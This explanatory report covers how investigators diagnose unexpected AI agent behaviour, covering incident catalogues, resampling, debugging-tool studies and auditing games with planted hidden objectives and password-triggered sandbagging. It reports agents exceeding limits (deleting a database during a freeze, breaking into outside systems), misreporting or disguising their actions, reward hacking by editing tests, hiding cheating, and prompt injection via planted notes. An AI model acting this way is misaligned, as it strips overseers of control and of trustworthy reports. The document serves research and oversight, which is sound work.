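# How people investigate unexpected behaviour in AI systems

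## What investigators look for and what they have to work with

Anomalous behaviour in an AI system is anything the system does that its developers or users did not intend or expect, whatever the cause and whoever is at fault. The term covers both a chatbot that starts flattering everyone and a program that breaks into another company's computers. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, had the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site, and the model filled in its form to say that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip ended up as spam and went no further, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Nobody had asked for a false tip, but a person who took "perform an example task on this page" literally might well have filled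 in the form too. An investigation has to settle whether the fault lay in the instruction or in the model.

Most of the cases investigators now study involve agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in many steps by using tools such as a terminal or a browser. At each step the model writes text, some of which may be a tool call, a request in a fixed format to run a command or open a page. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffolding, executes the call and returns the result, and the model writes its next step. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. The transcript is the stored record of one run, with the instructions, the written reasoning, the actions and the results.

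Developers usually try agents out in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep mistakes from affecting real systems. A test there is called an evaluation, and a scorer, which may be a simple program or another model, decides whether each attempt succeeded. Developers also train models on scored tasks, adjusting them to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the scorer gives full marks to an agent that edits a program's tests instead of fixing the program, training makes the agent more likely to edit tests. Getting the score without doing the task is called reward hacking. Misalignment is a broader and more disputed term for a model pursuing goals its developers or users would not approve of. It is often impossible to tell from a single run whether reward hacking reflects misalignment or just literal-mindedness.

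METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a Frontier Risk Report in May 2026 on the agents that AI companies use internally. Its companion collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five cases involved some of both, and in 5 the agent's steps could have fooled the user even on a closer look. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously.

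The 44 cases cannot be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and kept the ones that looked most interesting after a quick review. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models, which probably reflects how much each company reports more than how often its agents misbehave. METR also cannot rule out that companies missed or withheld much worse incidents. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of episodes, according to an Axios report cited in Parekh (2026), *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*.

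### Why the cause is hard to find

When an ordinary program misbehaves, a programmer can in principle trace the fault to a line of code that somebody wrote. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted in training, and none of them is an instruction to fill in police forms. Even the developer may not know why a model behaved as it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts that after an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company could offer only the hypothesis that several changes, each of which looked beneficial, had caused the problem in combination. A security team investigating a break-in mostly looks for how an intruder got in, whereas here the organisation's own system took the action, often with permissions that somebody had given it.

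The same input can also give different results. A model produces text by choosing each next fragment at random from a weighted list of candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how likely it is to choose something other than the top candidate. If a model does something alarming in 1% of runs, an investigator who repeats the task 20 times has about an 82% chance (0.99 to the power 20) of never seeing it. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A report that a behaviour couldn't be reproduced is therefore of little use unless it includes the number of attempts.

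A wrong result can also look normal, which gives people little reason to investigate it. A crash is easy to notice, but an agent that has rigged the tests hands over code that passes them, and an agent that has invented its figures hands over a tidy report.

### From noticing to fixing

Unexpected behaviour has to be noticed before anyone can investigate it. Automatic monitors catch some cases, and annoyed users report others. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds, collects reports that users post on X. According to Digital Trends' *A new watchdog is tracking when AI goes rogue* (2026), the observatory logged more than 300 reports in July 2026 and over 1,600 since November 2025, and its staff think the true number is higher.

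The second step is to define which models, how many runs and what period are in scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises a list of questions METR proposed for this in July 2026. They include what safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident, whether separate copies of the model colluded, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. The last question concerns propensity, or how likely a model is to behave in a given way across situations.

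Scoping can fail without anyone noticing. To find tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, Anthropic (2026) searched roughly 141,000 transcripts using an analysis agent, an AI agent that searches and summarises records too large for people to read. The search found three break-ins into outside systems but missed a whole set of transcripts, in which a fourth incident later came to light.

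Reconstruction comes third, which means putting in order what the agent received, wrote and did, and what came back. Ezell and colleagues argue that the model's inputs and outputs are not enough for this, and that investigators also need the scaffolding's logs, the state of each tool before and after, and timestamps to link these records. Some records may be deleted or never stored. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. An investigator who starts in the sixth week after an incident may therefore have no records to work from.

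The fourth step is to explain the event, and for this Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into three groups. System factors are fixed features such as training data or the scaffolding code. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as the task, the tools and the text the agent came across. Cognitive errors are visible failures in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. (They use "cognitive" to classify behaviour, without claiming that the agent has a humanlike mind.) The groups form a chain. When an agent misreads a web page, the misreading is a cognitive error, the page that led to it is a contextual factor, and whatever made the model prone to misread the page is a system factor.

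An explanation at this stage fits the evidence but hasn't been tested. To test it, researchers change only the suspected cause and run the model again many times. They skip this step too often. Transformer reported in *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the UK's AI Security Institute had criticised many tests for scheming (a model covertly working against its overseers) for relying on anecdote and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. A proper re-run needs the same model version, the same settings and a faithful copy of the environment, all of which are easy to lose.

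The last step is to fix the problem, which depends on finding the root cause. This is the condition that must change for the behaviour not to recur, rather than the event that triggered it. METR wants investigators to ask whether the developer's planned fix would reliably address that condition. It thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to get the basic facts out sooner.

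### Levels of access

How far anyone gets through these steps depends on inspection access, meaning what an investigator may examine or use.

| Access to | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | That something happened, and what damage it did | The steps in between, and nearly everything about the cause |
| Transcripts | The order of events, the text the agent read, the reasoning it wrote | Whether the written reasoning drove the action, and how often the same would happen again |
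| The running model | How often the behaviour recurs, and which changes to the input alter it | Where the tendency came from |
| Internal activity (the numbers inside the network as it runs) | Signs of information that the model uses but never writes down | A sure translation of those signs into reasons, and their origin |
| Training data and methods | Whether training rewarded the behaviour, and, after retraining without the suspect data, whether that data caused it | A quick answer, since retraining costs a great deal and the cause may lie in a mixture |

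Moving from outputs to transcripts is probably the largest gain on the list, but transcripts can mislead. The chain of thought does not always match the process that produced the action. Ezell and colleagues also point to an experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the cheating. The record of an agent's actions may be false too. None of METR's 44 incidents involved an agent effectively erasing evidence from its logs. However, MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 made it appear that they had run different commands than they had. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, concludes that investigators should treat transcripts as untrusted input.

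Access also can't be ranked simply from least to most. Anyone can run and look inside a model whose weights are public, but they usually can't see what it trained on. Four outside organisations began assessments at OpenAI in November 2026, each on different terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one may work only with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, while another has "deep access" that nobody has defined. Anthropic has promised its outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to watch training and talk to staff, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Talking to staff matters whatever other access investigators have. For example, a log is much more useful when the person who set up the logging can explain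 what it leaves out.

### An invented case: the deleted archive

Suppose a small firm asks an agent to free up space on a server, telling it to delete old build files and keep the archives. The next morning the server has plenty of space, and the agent's last message reports a successful clean-up. The folder "archive" is still there, but "archive-old", which the firm also wanted to keep, is gone.

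Real cases of this sort have gone largely unexamined. AI Investigations, an unsigned website that catalogues them, lists a Replit agent that deleted a live database in July 2025 during an explicit freeze on changes, then wrongly claimed that nobody could restore it. Another agent emptied a Meta employee's inbox in February 2026 despite an instruction not to act. The site found no published investigation of either case, and the usual explanation of the second is the employee's own reconstruction.

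The deletion on the firm's server has at least five possible causes, and a broken tool is the easiest to check. Suppose the agent's command told the server to spare everything whose name begins with "archive", but the scaffolding dropped the wildcard before the command ran. An investigator can compare the command the model wrote, which is in the transcript, with the command that ran, which is in the server's log. If the two differ, a broken tool is very likely the cause, and a person who sends the same command through the same scaffolding will lose the same folder.

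Investigators next check for hostile text. Somebody may have left a note among the build files with an instruction for clean-up tools to delete "archive-old" first. Planting instructions in material that an agent will read is called prompt injection, and it can work on commercial products. Researchers showed that a single malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. The investigator needs the full text of everything the agent read before the deletion. Finding such a note proves little, because the agent may have ignored it, so the investigator has to repeat the run without the note.

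The instruction may have been unclear, since "the archives" might mean the folder with that exact name. To test this, investigators can show the instruction and the list of folders to a few colleagues and ask what they would delete. They can also name both folders in the instruction and run the agent again.

A mistaken belief about the environment is harder to establish. The server may be called "test-02", and the chain of thought may contain a remark that this is a test machine with nothing to lose. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes a similar mistake with much higher stakes. Anthropic's models had been told in a security exercise that they had no internet access when they did, and they took real companies' systems for part of the exercise. In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute could not determine from its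 agents' records how far the agents had treated the situation as fictional. The firm can at least add a sentence saying that the server is live and has no backup, and see whether the deletions stop.

The remaining explanation is a habit learned in training. Perhaps the developer trained the model on clean-up exercises in which the scorer measured free space and never checked which files had survived. The transcript might show no sign of this. The evidence would be that the behaviour continues when the instructions are clearer, the tools work properly and the model has correct information about the server, and that it also appears with other folders on other machines.

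To separate the last four, the firm uses resampling: it runs the model again from a chosen point in the transcript, many times, and counts. The choice of point matters. If the replay starts after the model has written that "archive-old" is safe to remove, nearly every run will delete it, which shows only that the plan leads to the act. So the firm starts before the first command, on a copy of the server, with 100 runs for each version:

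| Version | Runs in which "archive-old" disappears |
|---|---|
| Everything as it was | 34 |
| Planted note removed | 33 |
| Both folders named in the instruction | 6 |
| Both folders named, and a warning that the server is live | 5 |
| Original wording, previous release of the model | 0 |

The wording made a large difference. The note made no detectable difference, and neither did the warning once the wording was clear. But the previous release handled the same vague sentence, so something that changed between releases made the vagueness dangerous. (Zero in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.) The vague instruction triggered the deletion, and the root cause is probably in the newer model.

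The firm cannot investigate any further by itself. The developer could compare its change logs, search the training data for exercises that ignored deleted files, and retrain without them, though retraining would be expensive. Meanwhile, the firm can remove the agent's permission to delete anything in either folder, which would have saved the files whichever of the five causes was responsible.

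## Studies of developers finding faults in AI systems

The firm with the deleted archive listed the possible causes and tested them 100 runs at a time. Real developers work less systematically than that, even on ordinary software, where the same input usually gives the same result. For *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, Li and Coblenz (2026) watched seven professionals fix bugs while thinking aloud, then analysed recordings of five others who broadcast their work live. (Researchers build a grounded theory from observations instead of starting with a hypothesis.) The 17 tasks took about 11 hours in total. On average, the developers spent 12% of their time reproducing the bug, 57% working out what was happening, 13% writing a fix and 18% checking it.

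Little of that 57% looked like the scientific method that developers tend to describe in interviews. They made vague guesses and often left them untested. One had four ideas about what was wrong with a form, including "component conflicts" and a "connection issue", but checked none of them straight away and instead worked down through the layers of the program in order until the fault turned up in a single operator. Li and Coblenz also conclude that developers extend their understanding "just barely enough" to fix the bug. One developer, who knew less than 5% of a program of over a million lines, spent 52 minutes finding out which past change had made it freeze, because reading the code to see why would probably have taken longer.

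In 9 of the 17 tasks, the developer tested a first fix and then went back to working out the cause. This is sensible when checking a fix is quick and reliable, but agents make the check much less reliable. In the archive case, the folder disappeared in 34 of 100 runs, so a useless fix would have passed a single re-run about two times in three.

### Most recorded faults are ordinary ones

Investigators should probably start with mundane explanations. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected 13,602 closed bug reports and merged code changes from 40 open-source projects for building agents, then sorted the faults in a sample of 385 into 34 types. In 28% of the cases with a recorded cause, one component had passed data in a form the next couldn't handle, and in 22% an outside library had changed. Crashes, invalid data and failed installations made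 up most of the symptoms. Only 24 of the 352 symptoms they tallied, or 6.8%, were odd behaviour by an agent, such as repeating steps or ignoring its assigned role. They attributed half of those 24 to the way the software kept track of the agent's memory and earlier results.

The 6.8% figure is weak evidence of how often agents behave oddly. Most of the sample came from frameworks, the libraries people use to build agents, and only 37 of the 385 faults came from finished applications. The researchers also excluded reports that nobody could reproduce, treating them as noise. A model that does something alarming in one run out of a hundred would lead to that kind of report.

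Shah and colleagues then surveyed 145 practitioners, and 122 of them said the list covered the faults they had met. Some of the others described problems that seldom reach a bug tracker. One wrote that in many failures the model's output "looks correct but is logically wrong". Another complained that developers "cannot easily see the intermediate reasoning steps". A second study of bugs, *When Agents Fail* (2026), draws on 1,268 posts and code snippets from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Hugging Face forums. It also misses faults that developers haven't noticed, since people only ask for help once they know that something is wrong.

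### Whether people notice

Developers often miss faults in AI systems. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who oversaw AI agents writing code. They ran tests and looked over the results, but their checks didn't turn up the evidence they needed to spot a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. The number of defects they caught varied a lot from task to task, while their confidence stayed about the same. An investigator therefore can't learn much from a user's assurance that the agent's work looked normal.

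*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use software agents at work, 12 of them daily. The developers restrict what an agent can do before it starts, plan the work with it, watch it as it runs and review the result. Reviewing is hard because they have to read a lot of code they didn't write. Some therefore treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is right, which is reasonable for most bugs but doesn't work if the agent has rigged the tests.

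Following a set procedure seems to help people find faults. The US Army devised the After-Action Review, a debriefing in which a group compares what was supposed to happen with what did happen and asks why. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested a version for AI in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. A facilitator first explains the setting and the AI's objective. For each decision, the facilitator goes over what should have happened, and the person assessing the AI writes down what it did, why, and what they learned. The assessor finishes by drawing lessons from all the decisions.

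The 65 participants knew strategy games but had never taken a course in AI. They watched an AI lose a simplified StarCraft II battle, which paused at two decisions to show a diagram of the AI's search: the moves it had considered, the positions it predicted would follow and its estimated chance of winning. The diagrams contained ten known bugs. In one, the AI predicted two new soldiers of a certain type, although the only building that could make them produced one per round. A coin flip decided which participants used the procedure, and both groups saw the same diagrams.

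| Average per participant | With the procedure | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were real bugs | 18% | 12% |

People who report more problems usually raise more false alarms, so it is encouraging that the last row improved too. (Khanna and colleagues write that the procedure made people almost six times as likely to find a given bug. That figure is a ratio of odds, and the share of bugs found roughly tripled.)

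It isn't clear which part of the procedure caused the improvement. It made people explain each decision and finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and it let them label what they found. They also spent longer on the task, which may account for some of the gain. Even with the procedure, people missed about three-quarters of the bugs, although the researchers had exaggerated some of the bugs to make them visible and people knew that the AI was going to lose. The task was also easier than most investigations of language models. The diagram showed the search that the AI had carried out, whereas a chain of thought may not match the process behind an action, so people who look in a transcript for the reason a model did something could easily settle on a neat but wrong answer.

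### Testing a guess by editing the run

In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) interviewed five people at Microsoft who build teams of agents that work by sending each other messages. A single task could produce 50 to 100 messages or more, which the developers saved to one text file and read afterwards. Typically the agents made a reasonable plan, carried out the first few steps correctly and then got stuck. To try a fix, a developer had to restart the whole task, wait for it to reach the difficult step again, and repeat this several times because the same error might not come back.

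Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger to shorten the debugging loop. It saves every agent's state before each message, so a user can go back to any message, rewrite it and continue the run from there. The saved state is only approximate. A browsing agent returns to the same page and scroll position, but the tool can't restore the website's own state at the time or unsend an email.

Researchers tested AGDebugger on two questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, that a team of five agents consistently got wrong. One question asked how many at-bats the Yankee with the most walks had in the 1977 regular season. Six participants had 15 minutes per run to look for the errors, using AGDebugger for one run and a cut-down version without resets for the other. They read for about ten minutes before editing anything. Five of the six preferred the full tool, but they described the errors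 equally well with both.

In the second part, eight new participants received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer one run to the right answer. Only two succeeded. Even so, the eight participants rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5 on average, higher than any other feature.

The rating makes sense if the purpose was to understand the run, because resetting let people test what would have happened if one message had been different. In 14 of their 24 edits, they made an instruction more specific. Other edits shortened an instruction or changed the plan. In one case, the planning agent had told the browsing agent to identify the player with the most walks and report his at-bats, and a participant changed this to sorting the table by walks and reading the first row. If the run succeeds after such a change, the developer has a reason to work on the planning agent rather than the browsing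 agent.

One success is weak support for that inference, because it may be luck. Participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had done anything, and one resorted to capital letters to stop the agents summarising a whole page. Epperson and colleagues suggest running the same edit several times, which is the resampling step from the archive case. Even an edit that reliably makes a run succeed shows only that the failure was avoidable. The browsing agent might have had trouble reading tables whatever its instructions, in which case the clearer instruction worked around the fault.

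Both successful participants had edited messages near the beginning. After a late edit, everything the agents have already written still influences them, and models tend to give uneven attention to long inputs. If an investigator changes the last message before a bad action and sees no difference, the wording may still have mattered.

In *AgentStepper*, Hutter and Pradel (2026) tested a debugger for coding agents with 12 participants. Participants interpreted runs correctly 64% of the time with the new tool and 60% with conventional ones, a difference too small to mean much in such a small group. Their average frustration fell from 5.4 to 2.4 out of 7. The debugger seems to make the work much less frustrating, but the study doesn't show that it makes people better at diagnosis.

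### From a few transcripts to thousands

Most investigations of agents begin with somebody reading a handful of failed runs to form a hypothesis. *Insights Generator* (2026) points out that a fault confined to one kind of task may never appear in those runs, and may be too rare to shift the overall scores. To count faults across many transcripts, researchers need labels, which they usually create by open coding. They read without a fixed list of categories, write down tentative names for what they see, and group the names as they find patterns. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), the annotators began with 50 random transcripts from one coding agent, and each proposed categories.

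Annotators can disagree at first even about simple categories. Two annotators working with Shah and colleagues separately judged which projects counted as agent software. They scored 0.32 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. After they discussed their disagreements and rewrote the criteria, they scored 0.83.

Inventing their own categories may also help people think. Khanna and colleagues let participants label problems however they liked. Those who named a concept, such as "bad prediction" or "battlefield counting issues", tended to find more of the bugs than those who wrote "problem2". The correlations were around 0.5, though people who understand a bug may simply give it a better name.

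When there is a lot to read, researchers let an AI do the first pass. The dataset behind *Failure as a Process* (2026) has 1,794 transcripts with more than 63,000 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited evidence for them, then two people separately read each transcript and made the final decisions. Their agreement was high, ranging from 0.78 to 0.94, but seeing the same draft may have raised it.

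Draft labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) automatically labelled every turn in 200 transcripts of agents looking for security holes. A second AI system checked the labels against the written definitions and found that they often confused general reading of the code with reading to test a particular suspicion. The correction changed 3,128 labels (9.5%), 3,065 of them in the same direction. Random mistakes would mostly have cancelled out, but these would have made the agents look much less purposeful than they were. People later checked 300 turns, including 100 borderline ones, but a single author judged the harder question of why the 67 failed runs had failed.

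*Insights Generator* describes a system of analysis agents. Some agents propose hypotheses from a small sample of transcripts, and the system reports only the hypotheses it confirms, along with how common each pattern is. For example, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the model had used Python for 112 of its wrong answers. In 94 of these, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematics. None of the 19 runs that included a cross-check caught this. Someone who read three or four of these transcripts would have seen code that ran each time, and might well have blamed the difficulty of the questions.

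### Know-how, colleagues and home-made tools

Investigators rely heavily on tacit knowledge, know-how gained by experience that they cannot fully put into words or rules. One developer in Li and Coblenz's study saw an error message that a junior colleague could not resolve and immediately guessed that two people had different versions of a library. A single web search settled it. Another developer barely knew the program but went straight to the right file, because the company named files the same way in all its projects.

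Outsiders don't know how a system was designed, and with agents they can easily fail to notice that they are missing something. Some AGDebugger participants told the browsing agent to visit three websites before replying. This was a reasonable request, but the edits failed because the agent's builders had designed it to handle one task per instruction. An ordinary program would probably have rejected the input with an error, but an agent accepts any text. The tool also let participants change each agent's settings, but none did, apparently because they feared breaking something.

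Judging a model's output also takes know-how. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on top of existing language models. The interviewees rely heavily on "vibe checks", trying the system out and judging it by feel. The researchers argue that this is a necessary adaptation to systems whose output varies and whose quality is hard to define. They have a point, since some of OpenAI's testers sensed that something was off about the flattering GPT-4o before its release.

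Some teams had plenty of evidence of failures but couldn't act on it, because they couldn't tell whether the fault was in the prompt, the model, or the step that fetches documents for the model. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap. Most of these teams reach the model through another company's interface, so they can change the prompt and the documents but can't inspect or change the model itself. They can still swap in another model and compare the results, as the firm with the deleted archive did.

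More access doesn't help much without someone who can interpret what it reveals. *PatchLens* (2026) describes a workshop where newcomers tried the logit lens, which shows the word a model is closest to predicting at each stage of its processing. Of the ten who finished, nine found something potentially interesting in their own prompts. But several had no view on whether such techniques could be trusted, or trusted this one because of the people running the workshop. One participant was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions".

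Experienced developers also get help from other people. In Li and Coblenz's recordings, one messaged a fellow maintainer to ask which part of the code had set off a problem, and another found the root cause while talking with viewers. Some read old code changes to learn what colleagues had been trying to do. One developer, investigating a slow page without access to the code behind it, wanted to talk to the team that owned it. This developer had to rely on intuition and trial and error, and hadn't solved the problem when the session ended.

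Investigators also make their own tools, mostly because nothing suitable exists. The Microsoft developers' text files are the crudest example and AGDebugger is a polished one. METR's staff also built tools during their inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

### Who was willing to be studied

All 19 people in Epperson and colleagues' interviews and experiments came from Microsoft, and nine of the 14 in the experiments were graduate students. Dhanorkar and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, wanted a wider group, but 12 of their 17 interviewees also worked there because confidentiality agreements and competition made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. Li and Coblenz found companies hesitant too, which is partly why they studied live broadcasts. They left out sessions in which AI did most of the debugging, so their baseline describes a way of working that is becoming less common.

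Some of these studies also used agents that are now out of date. When Epperson and colleagues ran their experiments, the best system on GAIA scored around 35%, and their agents failed at tasks like sorting a table. More capable agents probably make fewer mistakes that someone unfamiliar with them can spot in ten minutes of reading.

Researchers have also interviewed red-teamers, people who deliberately provoke a model to find out how it fails. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners, a method chosen partly because it is difficult to get permission to watch this work. The interviewers first read each person's published datasets and papers, to discourage idealised accounts. This was sensible, because the developers Li and Coblenz studied strayed far from the method that developers usually say they follow. *Organization Matters* (2025)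 draws on interviews with red-teamers at companies and universities, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) summarises an earlier interview study by Inie and colleagues, who identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques. This literature covers how people make a model fail more than how they work out why it failed.

Ethnographers study groups by observing them at length, and a 2024 ethnographic study by Ahmed and colleagues comes closest to observing how developers investigate faults. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions, and noted how heavily the community relies on trust and reputation. They did not sit with a team inside a leading AI company while it investigated a real incident. AI safety research rarely studies people. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 2,182 AI safety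 papers from 2020 to 2025, of which about 1% studied people and 0.8% drew on deployed systems.

Another weakness of interviews is that the interviewer rarely knows what was actually wrong with the system. A developer may give a convincing account of finding a fault but have settled on the wrong one. Khanna and colleagues could tell how much their participants missed only because they had a list of all ten bugs beforehand.

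## Experiments in which investigators hunt for a planted fault

Khanna and colleagues needed the full list of bugs to count the ones people missed. Auditing games for language models also rely on a known answer. A red team trains a hidden trait into a model, and other people or AI agents try to identify it. Since the red team knows the trait, researchers can check who was right. They can also give investigators different tools or inspection access and measure how much each helps. In real incidents, nobody has the answer to check against, so an investigator who settles on a neat but wrong explanation may never find out.

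### A model trained to please its grader

Later games build on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025. They built a model that exploits quirks in reward models and conceals that it does so. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, then train the chatbot to score well with it. If the reward model has a quirk, such as overrating long answers, the chatbot learns to exploit it.

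*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault planted in Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers continued the model's basic training on texts that included invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models were said to share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others weren't, such as a dislike of answers that send people to a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the preferences in conversation while hiding that it was doing so.

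This could have produced 47 separate habits instead of a general aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, using a copy they made from Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights are public. They left five preferences out of the conversational training, so the copy had only read about them. The training made it act on those five more often too, which separate habits wouldn't explain.

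Four teams who didn't know how the original model had been trained then investigated it. To succeed, a team had to not only spot the model's odd habits but also discover that they came from what it had learned about errors in reward models. Three teams succeeded. All three could examine the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. This suggests that greater access helps, but only one team had the lower level of access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky.

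### The three main tools

Searching the training data is the most direct method when the cause is written down there. Investigators use semantic search, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording. An investigator who has noticed chocolate in strange recipes can search for reward models and preferences, and may find the invented Oxford paper within a few queries. Outsiders can rarely do this, because companies seldom share training data.

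Almost anyone can question a model in conversation, but direct questions fail if the model has learned to deny everything. Investigators can instead have it write the user's next message, or continue a text in which a third person describes an assistant with strange habits. In the original experiment, the concealment training did not fully cover these cases. Marks and colleagues found that 1.2% of the invented user messages and 11.4% of the third-person texts revealed information about the biases. In the copy by Sheshadri and colleagues, both methods stopped working after the concealment training, so investigators can't rely on them.

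A sparse autoencoder is a tool for interpreting a language model's internal activity. At each fragment of text, the model's state is a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number usually helps represent many unrelated ideas. The autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that learns to rebuild this list from a much longer list of "features", only a few of which can be active at once. Because of that limit, a feature often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as programming errors or French cooking. Researchers (or another AI model) label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. An investigator can then see which features are active when the model behaves oddly.

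In the copy, one feature was active when the model added a country's population in brackets, wrote needless decimals, recommended a film or urged people to vote, which strongly suggests that these habits have something in common. But in the original Llama model the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so its label would have been misleading. Sheshadri and colleagues weren't sure that finding the feature would have helped a team win.

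### Agents in place of human teams

Each person can play a given game only once, since afterwards they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced human auditors with AI agents that question and examine another model. An investigator agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools (tools for reading a model's internal activity) solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts, and it tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

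This gain is smaller than it sounds, because five independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one right answer about half the time (1 − 0.87^5). So either the agents kept making the same mistakes, or the pooling step sometimes discarded the right answer. The researchers also developed the agent on the same game they tested it on, which probably inflates the figures.

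Anthropic tested two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs its test correctly separated models that had the behaviour from models that didn't. The other holds hundreds of probing conversations at once and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. However, somebody has to read the many suspicious transcripts it produces. Anthropic later used auditing agents in its assessments of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

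Agents can repeat a game, so researchers can remove one tool at a time and see what changes. These tests showed that agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same texts as the target model, including the Oxford documents, but not with one that hadn't been trained on them. The first autoencoder may therefore have been an indirect way of searching the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a different tool, the natural language autoencoder, to get around this. One copy of the model turns an internal state into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training favours descriptions that make the rebuilt state more accurate. The descriptions can still get details wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. The researchers trust broad themes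 that recur over several neighbouring words more than specifics.

Agents equipped with this tool could find the root cause of the Marks model's behaviour without any access to training data, while ordinary sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, got one that included chocolate, and found descriptions of the model's state that mentioned known reward model biases. The tool helped agents link the model's odd habits to a cause, but it didn't help them find significantly more of those habits.

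There are two reasons for caution. First, the researchers made the tool from the target model itself, so the tool had indirectly absorbed the Oxford documents. A developer auditing its own model could do the same, but an outsider would need the weights. Second, the researchers rewrote the marking rules to credit evidence found in internal activity, which the earlier rules had undervalued. The change seems fair, but it favours the new tool.

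Agents that could search only the early training texts also did better than agents that could search all the training data. Agents with full access mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected misalignment to come from, but the Oxford documents were in the early texts.

### When the models hide their abilities

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder version of the game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do in a test. This matters because developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly from tests of dangerous abilities. The red team supplied five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to say which were sandbagging and on which tests. Three of the models were honest, so the blue team could accuse one by mistake. That wasn't possible in the experiment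 by Marks and colleagues, which included no innocent models.

The red team made both sandbaggers by training a large model to copy the answers of a much smaller one unless the input contained a password. For the model called Oak, the password was the number of spaces indenting its list of tools. To attract suspicion, the red team also gave some models harmless oddities such as double negatives or sudden switches into Greek, Chinese or Arabic. The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine internal activity. It then got 80 more person-hours, with permission to train the models.

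| Model | What it was | Blue team's confidence that it was sandbagging, before training access | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, with language switches | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

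The blue team got one model right before it had training access and two afterwards. Guessing would have done about as well. (The percentages are probably a little inflated, because the rules required at least 90% confidence in a sandbagger to win.)

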